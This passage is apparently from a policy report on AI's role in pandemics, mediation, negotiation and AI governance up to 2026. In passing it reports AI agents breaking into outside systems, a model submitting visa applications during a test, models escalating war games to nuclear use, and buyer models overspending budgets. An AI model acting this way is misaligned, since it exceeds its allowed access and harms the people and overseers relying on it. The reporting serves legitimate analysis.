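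None of this evidence gives a reliable figure for how much AI has raised the risk of an attack. It does suggest that if a chatbot's mistakes hold back an untrained attacker, they will also hold back an untrained health worker who relies on it in a clinic.

### Noticing an outbreak

AI was used for early warning of disease outbreaks before the current assistants existed. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system in Boston that scans news and social media for signs of disease, picked up reports of an unidentified pneumonia in Wuhan. It rated the alert three out of five for seriousness. About half an hour later, ProMED, a network run by human experts, sent a more detailed warning. Most governments did little for weeks after receiving either warning.

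Software of this kind relies on written reports, so it can miss a disease if nobody writes about the first cases or if doctors mistake them for something familiar. Testing samples avoids some of this problem. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains that designed proteins can capture a pathogen from a sample and make it easier to detect. Radical Numerics, a start-up, claims that its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, which would be useful in a remote clinic. Both approaches use specialised models and still require someone to collect a sample.

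### Finding vaccines and drugs

AI's clearest success against a pandemic was finding a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI, a British company, used a specialised system that searches for links between drugs, proteins and diseases, and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Later, in the large British RECOVERY trial, 12% of hospital patients who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received only the usual care.

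All five links held in this case. Doctors gave patients baricitinib, which the system had helped to identify, and a randomised trial showed that the drug reduced deaths. The AI's contribution is less certain, because doctors were already trying other drugs that calm the immune system and might have tried baricitinib anyway. The case also predates ChatGPT by almost three years.

Newer specialised models can design biological material from scratch. Some groups have made proteins that bind to influenza virus or to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, which could become treatments. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported 16 working viruses with AI-designed genomes. These viruses infect bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The work also shows why screening matters, because a model that can design useful viruses may be a step towards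 one that can design harmful viruses.

General models have started to contribute too. Hindustan Times describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds of experiments, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a standard protein, although people still had to keep the equipment running. The cost of the ingredients fell about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. Cheaper protein could lower the cost of some drug research, but ingredients are a small part of getting a vaccine to patients. Researchers also have to test it on animals, then on people, and manufacture it to a standard that a regulator will accept.

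### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

In May 2026 the World Health Organization declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus an international emergency. Bundibugyo, first identified in Uganda in 2007, is one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease, which spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died. The existing Ebola vaccines and antibody treatments targeted a different species, the Zaire virus, so responders could not rely on them.

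Health authorities recognised the outbreak late. Early Ebola is easy to confuse with malaria or typhoid, and a widely used automated test detects only the Zaire virus, so a patient with Bundibugyo can test negative. If cases double every two weeks, a six-week delay in responding lets an outbreak grow eightfold. An AI assistant might have told a doctor that a negative result did not rule out other kinds of Ebola, but this would have helped only if the doctor suspected Ebola, asked the assistant, and could send a sample to a laboratory with the right test.

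Late detection also makes forecasting harder, since nobody can project an epidemic accurately without knowing roughly how many people already have the disease. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models were worse at forecasting fast-growing trends, which include epidemics. An accurate forecast is most useful to a health ministry that has spare beds and nurses and needs to know where to send them.

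The most direct use of a recent language model was in vaccine research. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, used GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for the life sciences, in an emergency. This establishes two links, access and use. To show a changed decision, CEPI would have to name a vaccine candidate or an experiment that its scientists chose because of the model. A better outcome would be a vaccine that worked and reached people sooner than it would have without GPT-Rosalind.

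OpenAI also started a programme called Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026, and Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab followed in the autumn. Both may give defenders better tools, but their creation is not evidence that safety has improved. Such evidence would include a treatment that enters trials sooner or a detection system that finds a real outbreak.

Shortages of money and staff, mistrust and armed conflict all limited the response to the 2026 outbreak. Such problems can seriously weaken a response even when an effective vaccine exists. When Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, health workers had a highly effective vaccine against the species responsible, Zaire, and gave it to more than 300,000 people. The epidemic still lasted almost two years and killed 2,287 people. Armed groups attacked clinics, and many families hid sick relatives because they distrusted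 the response teams.

In an outbreak, assistants can help by translating leaflets, summarising the day's reports or drafting answers for a telephone helpline. They are less dependable when frightened people consult them directly, because users may leave out symptoms, as participants did in Bean and colleagues' medical trial. If the disease's first signs resemble malaria, such an omission could lead to an infectious patient being sent home.

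Much stronger AI could probably shorten the search for a Bundibugyo vaccine, which would save lives in an outbreak without one. It would do less about the problems of 2018 to 2020, when a vaccine existed but people who needed it were behind a front line or refused to open the door. An AI system could advise a vaccination team on how to approach a hostile village, perhaps very well, but the team would still need enough staff, protection on the road, and villagers willing to listen.

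## AI as an aid to agreement between opposed parties

An agreement to limit weapons or divide scarce water leaves each side with less than it wanted, unlike the end of an epidemic, which benefits nearly everyone. AI could help opposed parties reach such agreements by finding statements that both sides already accept, or by suggesting that each side concede on issues that matter more to the other. It could speed up bargaining by reading every party's position in minutes and, as Forethought suggests, working out what different coalitions would think of a large range of possible agreements. It could also check whether the parties keep their promises.

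### A bargain that a mediator can find

Suppose two countries, Upstream and Downstream, share a river. They are negotiating over how much water Upstream's dam releases in the dry season and what Downstream pays for the dam's electricity. Each country scores possible deals out of 100. Upstream gives 70 points to getting its way on the electricity price and 30 to getting its way on water. Downstream gives 70 to water and 30 to the price. If the talks fail, each country keeps its present arrangement, which it scores at 55.

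| Result | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 55 | 55 |
| Split the difference on both issues | 50 | 50 |
| Upstream gets its price, Downstream gets its water | 70 | 70 |

Both countries would rather have no deal than split the difference, even though that looks fair. They could easily miss the trade worth 70 points to each, because neither wants to admit which issue it cares about less. If Downstream says it can live with expensive electricity, Upstream may accept that concession and keep haggling over water. A mediator who hears both sides' priorities in confidence can propose the trade immediately.

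Negotiators don't need AI to work through two issues, but 20 issues with three options each produce about 3.5 billion possible packages, which software can search much faster than a diplomat can.

Lying can still prevent a deal. Suppose Upstream falsely tells the mediator that having no deal is worth 76 points to it. The mediator must then also give Upstream a fifth of what is at stake on water, so Upstream gets 76 points and Downstream gets 56, barely enough for Downstream to accept. If Downstream tells the same lie too, no package gives both sides 76 points, and the mediator wrongly concludes that no deal is possible.

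### A dilemma that good advice does not solve

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each decide whether to delay a risky model for more tests. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A releases | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, each deciding whether to release or delay, face a prisoner's dilemma. If B delays, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. An honest and accurate AI adviser that considered only A's payoff would therefore tell A to release, and B's adviser would tell B the same. Both developers would end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by delaying. A more capable adviser wouldn't help, because the advice was already correct for each of them. A mediator could propose that both delay, but each would gain by agreeing and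 then breaking its promise.

The result can change if the developers expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Each could delay until the other cheats by releasing, then release in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round, delaying is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ) in total, while cheating now is worth 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ), so delaying is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. An AI adviser could usefully point this out. But the threat of retaliation fails if cheating goes unnoticed, or if a developer expects one release to give it such a lead that later rounds won't matter.

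### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test of AI as a mediator is about common ground rather than trades. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Small groups of people in Britain, usually five at a time, used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

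1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election.
3. Members rank the statements that the system shows them, and the winner goes back to the group.
4. Each member privately criticises the winner, and the system drafts revised statements.
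5. Members rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system. The election counts the order of people's preferences and ignores their strength. The essay suggests that systems that compare strengths, as Upstream did, may be easier to exploit by exaggerating.

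The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for winning, but they were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced diplomat.

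Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split 80% to 20% scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have contributed to the increase.

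It may not have mattered that the mediator was an AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement won. The procedure may explain most of the convergence, in which case the AI's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person takes several minutes.

None of the groups had to act on their agreement. A member could endorse a statement about taxes without paying any more tax. The system was also specialised, built on a language model from 2022. It performed better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger general model that the researchers had instructed but not trained for the task, so its results are weak evidence about what an ordinary assistant would do in 2024 or now.

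Critics have also questioned whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's view of deliberation, in which discussion should not be steered towards agreement. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue more broadly against treating democracy's problems as technical ones. These objections matter less for two countries at war, which need terms both can accept more than they need an ideal discussion.

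Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest in a letter to *Science* that people may trust an AI mediator because it seems objective, without understanding the design choices behind it. If so, a biased mediator might go unnoticed. MINT Lab summarises the letter in *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*.

### Newer models, and some real money

A study with real money at stake gave some support to that worry. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide a donation budget between charities. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went. The experiments involved 879 people and $7,200 in donations. In the larger experiment, with 675 people, each group held one discussion without AI and two with it.

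The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them. The main reason they gave was that the discussion felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, though this analysis was exploratory and chance may have exaggerated the largest shifts. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI influenced the result.

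The discussions lasted only five minutes and used small, fast models from 2025, such as GPT-5 mini. A stronger model with more time might do better. But the participants had an easier task than most negotiators, since they were giving away someone else's money and had a reason to agree.

AI did help groups whose members wanted the same thing. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task. Each member had some facts the others lacked, so a group could reliably identify the best candidate only by pooling them. GPT-5, which was not told which candidate was best, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early favourites. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI, 26 of the 46 where the AI addressed the whole group, and 26 of the 46 where it messaged members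 privately.

The improvement from 33% to 57% is large, and it came from a fairly recent general model. Many failures of government resemble the task, because one agency often holds a fact that another needs. But the members had no reason to hide anything, and they earned a bonus only if they all chose correctly. A reminder to speak up won't get Upstream and Downstream to reveal their priorities, which they keep secret on purpose.

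AI may also help people prepare for an argument. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,173 Americans discussed contested policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to examine their own views and imagine their opponents' reasoning. Their groups had better discussions than groups that had watched an unrelated video, by 0.31 standard deviations, so the average chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. The benefit came mainly from groups with members on both sides.

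The language model that served as the chatbot also graded the discussions for features such as respect and the quality of reasons. The researchers checked its grades against another model's and against people's judgements of 108 messages, which makes the result more credible. However, people can have a better discussion and understand each other perfectly without reaching agreement, for example when both sides want the same river.

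*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment, the one closest to a dispute between two parties. In it, 38 students prepared for a simulated quarrel between roommates by talking to an AI or a human mediator for about ten minutes. The experiment mainly measured the students' own ratings, such as their trust in the mediator and their confidence about the negotiation. These ratings can't show whether the students would have settled the quarrel, and the experiment by Parisi and colleagues is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as success.

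Deliberation is also hard to scale. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would save people time, but they would then have to accept an agreement they had not reached themselves.

### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

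Civic projects in Taiwan and Kentucky were more closely connected to real decisions. On 23 March 2024, 447 Taiwanese citizens met online in 44 small groups to discuss how large platforms should deal with false information and deepfakes (realistic forgeries made with AI). According to the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the platform gave people time-limited turns to speak, encouraged quiet members and produced live transcripts. Without this automation, the organisers would probably have needed dozens of human moderators.

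Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says that the government turned the citizens' ideas into law, and that advertisements in which scammers impersonate someone then fell by more than 94% within a year. Tang also says that over 85% of the participants were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it. If these claims are right, the assembly is one of the best examples of technology helping people agree on a policy that worked.

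The timing fits Tang's account. The cabinet approved the fraud bills in May (Taipei Times, 2024), and the main act took effect on 31 July, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024). But the ministry describes the assembly more cautiously than Tang does. It says that the results correspond to a bill the cabinet had recently proposed, but does not say that they caused it. The cabinet's bills also included longer prison sentences and wider police powers, which were not among the assembly's four topics.

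Crediting the assembly with the outcome would require evidence of which clauses the government added or changed because of it. To credit AI, one would also have to show that human moderators could not have produced the same recommendations. The subject was also fairly easy to agree on, because hardly any citizens want to defend deepfake scammers. The platforms had more to lose, but parliament could pass a law without their agreement.

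### Bowling Green's plan for 2050

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. In 2025, nearly 8,000 residents took part in a month-long online conversation about what they wanted the area to become. They used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Polis groups people who vote alike and shows which statements unite or divide the groups. Residents submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes.

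Sensemaker, a Google tool that runs on Gemini, then organised the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says this saved 28 days of work on average. That figure is plausible, but it comes from the company that makes the tool. Volunteers in eight groups reviewed the results along with their own ideas and wrote recommendations. The BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) combines these recommendations into nine priorities. The organisers presented it to the county's governing body in April 2026. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) says that the strategic plan is the basis for a new comprehensive plan.

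The project got further than most experiments because people in charge of planning adopted what it produced. For example, the county's chief executive told the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% positive feedback, and the plan promises to invest in the riverfront. The county might have invested in it anyway, because popular projects often have supporters in government already.

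The votes also left out the hardest part of an agreement, which is deciding what to build first and whose taxes should pay for it. A resident could approve of the riverfront, a bigger convention centre and an indoor sports complex, all of which are in the plan, without making either choice. Common ground is a useful start, but the main test in Bowling Green will come when two popular projects compete for the same money. Participants were also self-selected and made up only about 5% of the county's population. The organisers' approach has since inspired a national project called "We the People", according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*.

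### When AI bargains for one side

Unlike a mediator, an AI negotiator works for only one of the parties. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues at MIT reported on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Negotiators with a warm manner did better on the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share, which may only move money from one side to the other.

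Unequal models can make this worse. In another 2025 study, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain over consumer products as buyers and sellers. More capable models got better deals, and some buyers' models exceeded their budgets. If a rich country can afford a much better negotiator than a poor one, AI could make agreements both quicker and less fair. The poor country may then refuse to negotiate through AI.

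These experiments used simulated bargains and older models, so the exact results may not hold for current models. The underlying problem applies to newer models too, because an assistant that does what its user wants will try to win if the user wants to win.

### Simulated wars

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used war games to test how language models act in a crisis. The models controlled eight fictional countries that could negotiate, trade, build up their forces or attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, which suggests that this training helps.

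Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed from them on some important choices. Such a comparison is more informative than a war game played by AI alone, because human players can also be alarmingly aggressive when no lives are at stake.

Newer models still escalated simulated conflicts. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none accommodated its opponent or withdrew.

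The models were playing leaders in an invented crisis, and stories about nuclear crises tend to include nuclear weapons. A president would also ask different questions and could ignore the answers. The 95% figure therefore doesn't estimate the chance of nuclear war if a president consults a chatbot, but the results are a good reason not to assume that more capable models give calmer advice. The games also test a different skill from mediation, and a model that plays an aggressive leader could still write a fair compromise.

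### Translation, summaries and terms

Much of diplomats' use of AI resembles the office work in the civil-service trials. The US State Department, for example, has an internal chatbot, StateChat, that helps staff translate, summarise and draft. Faster translation is valuable in talks between people who share no language. But showing that AI influenced an agreement would require evidence that one side made a proposal or accepted a term because of it.

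Mediators have also used AI to consult the public. In 2020, the United Nations mission in Libya used software from Remesh to hold online discussions with about 1,000 Libyans at a time. The software, which predates current assistants, quickly showed mediators which answers had wide support. This could give ordinary people some influence over peace talks, but armed groups can reject terms that most of the public would accept.

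An AI summary of the other side's offer can influence the official who reads it. If the official reads nothing else, they may never learn about a concession the summary left out. A sycophantic assistant might also describe a flexible offer as rigid because the official expects the other side to be unreasonable.

StateChat and the Libyan consultations are not evidence that AI changed the terms of an agreement. The Habermas Machine, the charity experiment and the war games cannot be either, because none involved real negotiations between states or companies. The cases in Taiwan and Bowling Green come closer to being evidence, but public authorities in both places could act without the consent of every party that stood to lose.

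### Checking compliance

Better inspection could do more for the two AI developers than better advice. Suppose they agree to delay, and an inspector looks for cheating. The inspector catches a developer that releases its model with probability p, but wrongly accuses one that has kept its promise with probability q. An accused developer pays a penalty of F points. If B delays, A now expects 3 − qF from delaying and 5 − pF from releasing. Delaying is better when

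(p − q) × F > 2.

When this holds, A does better by delaying even if B releases, so the dilemma disappears. If an inspector catches 60% of cheats and wrongly accuses 10% of honest developers, the penalty must be more than 4 points. If AI raises the detection rate to 90% without adding false alarms, a penalty of just over 2.5 points is enough. Better inspection can therefore make an agreement possible when the parties would not accept a harsher penalty.

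A confidential AI inspector of the kind Forethought proposes could report whether a developer had stopped training and disclose nothing else. Both sides would still have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the software and that the developer had no computers hidden from the inspector. These are partly problems of hardware and access, so a more intelligent inspector would solve them only in part.

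Forethought also suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions. This would remove the temptation to forgive a powerful cheat, but the parties would have to give the system real power over them before they knew who would break the treaty. If they keep that power, even perfect detection achieves little when nobody is willing to impose the penalty. When the penalty F is zero, both developers release their models even though the inspector accurately reports it.

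## What governments and companies agreed and failed to agree, 2023–2026

While assistants spread, governments and companies kept negotiating over AI and over older risks such as pandemics and pollution. AI was the subject of these talks when a summit discussed dangerous models, and an aid to them if a delegate asked an assistant to compare two drafts of a treaty. Only its use as an aid bears directly on whether aligned AI helps address other risks, but the talks about AI also matter because it gave governments a new and fast-changing problem.

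### A test fixed in advance

Anyone who looks for failures after the event will find plenty. A fair record needs a definition that does not depend on how a case turned out, so a failure here means one of three things:

- a government, company or international body missed a goal it had stated
- it withdrew a commitment
- a known risk remained without an agreed measure. A risk counts as known only if the governments concerned have named it in a joint statement.

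A success is a goal met, a commitment kept or a new measure agreed. A goal reached late counts first as a failure, then as a success. The test doesn't measure whether a goal was wise, so postponing a bad law would count as a failure.

| Aim or commitment | Date set | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared thresholds for severe AI risk | February 2025 | Missed |
| UN scientific panel on AI | None | Achieved |
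| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Applied on time |
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US executive order on AI safety | None | Withdrawn in January 2025 |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | None | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Controls and audits under the White House accord | December 2026 and January 2027 | Pending |
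| US–China channel for AI incidents | None | Agreed in September 2026, not known to be working |
| WHO pandemic agreement | May 2024 | Adopted a year late |
| Annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines | May 2026 | Missed, new target May 2027 |
| Plastics treaty | End of 2024 | Missed, talks resume in March 2027 |
| High seas treaty | None | In force since January 2026 |
| First indicators for the global chemicals framework | None | Adopted in November 2026 |

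Some negotiations clearly continued to fail, and others continued to succeed. The table cannot show how often negotiations failed overall, because it lists prominent ones, which tend to be difficult.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety. They declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and named cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control among their concerns. The United States and China both signed the declaration. The governments also backed an international scientific report on advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with editions published in January 2025 and February 2026.

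At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They would define in these frameworks what level of risk they considered intolerable, and they promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. About a dozen companies had published a framework by the deadline, but several signatories had not. Governments at Seoul agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but they agreed on none there. The Paris summit focused more on investment and innovation. About 60 countries signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

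In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Participation in the summits had therefore grown, but governments had not agreed on a common limit for any of the dangers they named at Bletchley.

The United Nations moved slowly but did what it had promised. In 2024 its members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. They settled the details in August 2025, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel is a limited success because it can assess evidence but cannot make rules.

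### Laws and their delays

The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties for companies that make general-purpose models applied on schedule in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028.

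The EU missed its own date for enforcing the duties. The technical standards on how companies should comply were not ready, and enforcing the duties without them might have been worse than waiting. The amendment also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

American policy changed direction more sharply. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In June 2026 Trump issued his own order on reviewing the most capable models, which Anthropic and OpenAI called an important step, according to Fortune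 (2026).

Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation in September 2026, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called consensus "elusive" and said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals a House task force on AI had made less than two years earlier. The second explanation is convenient for a politician who has not passed a law, but it has some merit, because a legislature that needs three years to agree on a bill will struggle to regulate models that change every few months.

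US states filled part of the gap. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but a year later signed a milder one that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which covers similar ground, takes effect in January 2027. Colorado postponed its law on automated decisions before it took effect. Duball notes that most state efforts concern narrower subjects such as chatbots, so they do little about the risks named at Bletchley.

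### What companies promised

In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

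This is the problem facing developers A and B, for whom delaying alone is the worst result. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic still gave up a promise it had made before it came under pressure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later became the most prominent advocate of an industry-wide slowdown. That position is consistent with giving up a promise to stop alone, but it gives the public no commitment to rely on until others agree.

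On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a weaker joint accord at the White House after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, submit to outside evaluation and have an independent board committee review the results. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

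The government did follow up with a task force, and Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). It had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

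On 3 December, about nine weeks after the accord, the task force and the companies set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety.
- By the same day, it announces a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
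- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum standards for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These are goals that outsiders can check, which most summit declarations lack. But each company hires its own auditor, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding. In the inspection example, catching a cheat made no difference when the penalty was zero. Here, if outsiders learn what the auditor found, a company could lose customers or investors over a bad audit, so the penalty may be above zero.

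### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these did not become regular. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, when they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They did not sign a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The agents' break-ins make the channel's purpose clear. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government could assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investment manager, says in the same article that the announcement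 left questions open, including what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

Nobody had answered those questions publicly by mid-November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides were still creating the channel, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The next exchange under the dialogue was due that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held a session. By contrast, the trade board the leaders established in May held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

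Bessent said the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it comes from a television interview. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) shows that China's state news agency used vaguer words, quoting Xi only on keeping AI under human control. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

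Beijing suspended an earlier military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but hardly used it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites a South China Morning Post report. A hotline is most useful during a dispute, which is also when one side is most likely to stop answering. The agreement of September 2026 is a success under the test because it created a measure for a known risk, but it will reduce that risk only if each government answers when the other calls.

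### The pandemic agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, aiming to finish by May 2024. They adopted it on 20 May 2025. WHO calls it the world's first pandemic agreement. It is legally binding on countries that join, but none can join yet because the members put off the hardest part to an annex.

The annex covers the exchange of pathogen samples and genetic data for vaccines. When a dangerous pathogen appears, laboratories everywhere need the samples and data to develop tests and vaccines, and the country where it appears wants a guarantee that its own people will get some of those vaccines. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it free. The annex has to specify which companies and laboratories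 take part, what contracts they sign and who controls the data.

Once a country has put a virus's genetic sequence online, it has nothing left to bargain with, while a drug company does not want to promise doses before it knows what it will receive. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* describes a proposal by the African Group of countries to let states or regions keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would need one contract with the country or regional hub for access and another with WHO for sharing the benefits. This would protect the countries that supply samples, but it could delay research in the first days of an outbreak if the contracts were not ready in advance.

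WHO members missed the May 2026 deadline for the pandemic agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) and gave themselves another year. In September they were still discussing the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential and the role of laboratories and databases. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with progress on both access and benefit-sharing but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow in early 2027.

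The pandemic agreement cannot yet enter into force. Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) says that countries can ratify it only after they have settled the exchange. The Ebola outbreak in Congo was still going on when the ninth round of talks began. The United States, where companies make many of the vaccines in question, left WHO in January 2026. Its departure weakens any supply guarantee, even if the remaining members finish on time.

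### Plastics and chemicals

In March 2022 governments agreed to write a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. They failed to agree on a text in Busan that December and again in Geneva in August 2025. They mainly disagree over whether to limit plastic production or only manage the waste better. Countries that export oil and petrochemicals would lose money from a limit, while plastic that small island states neither made nor used washes up on their beaches.

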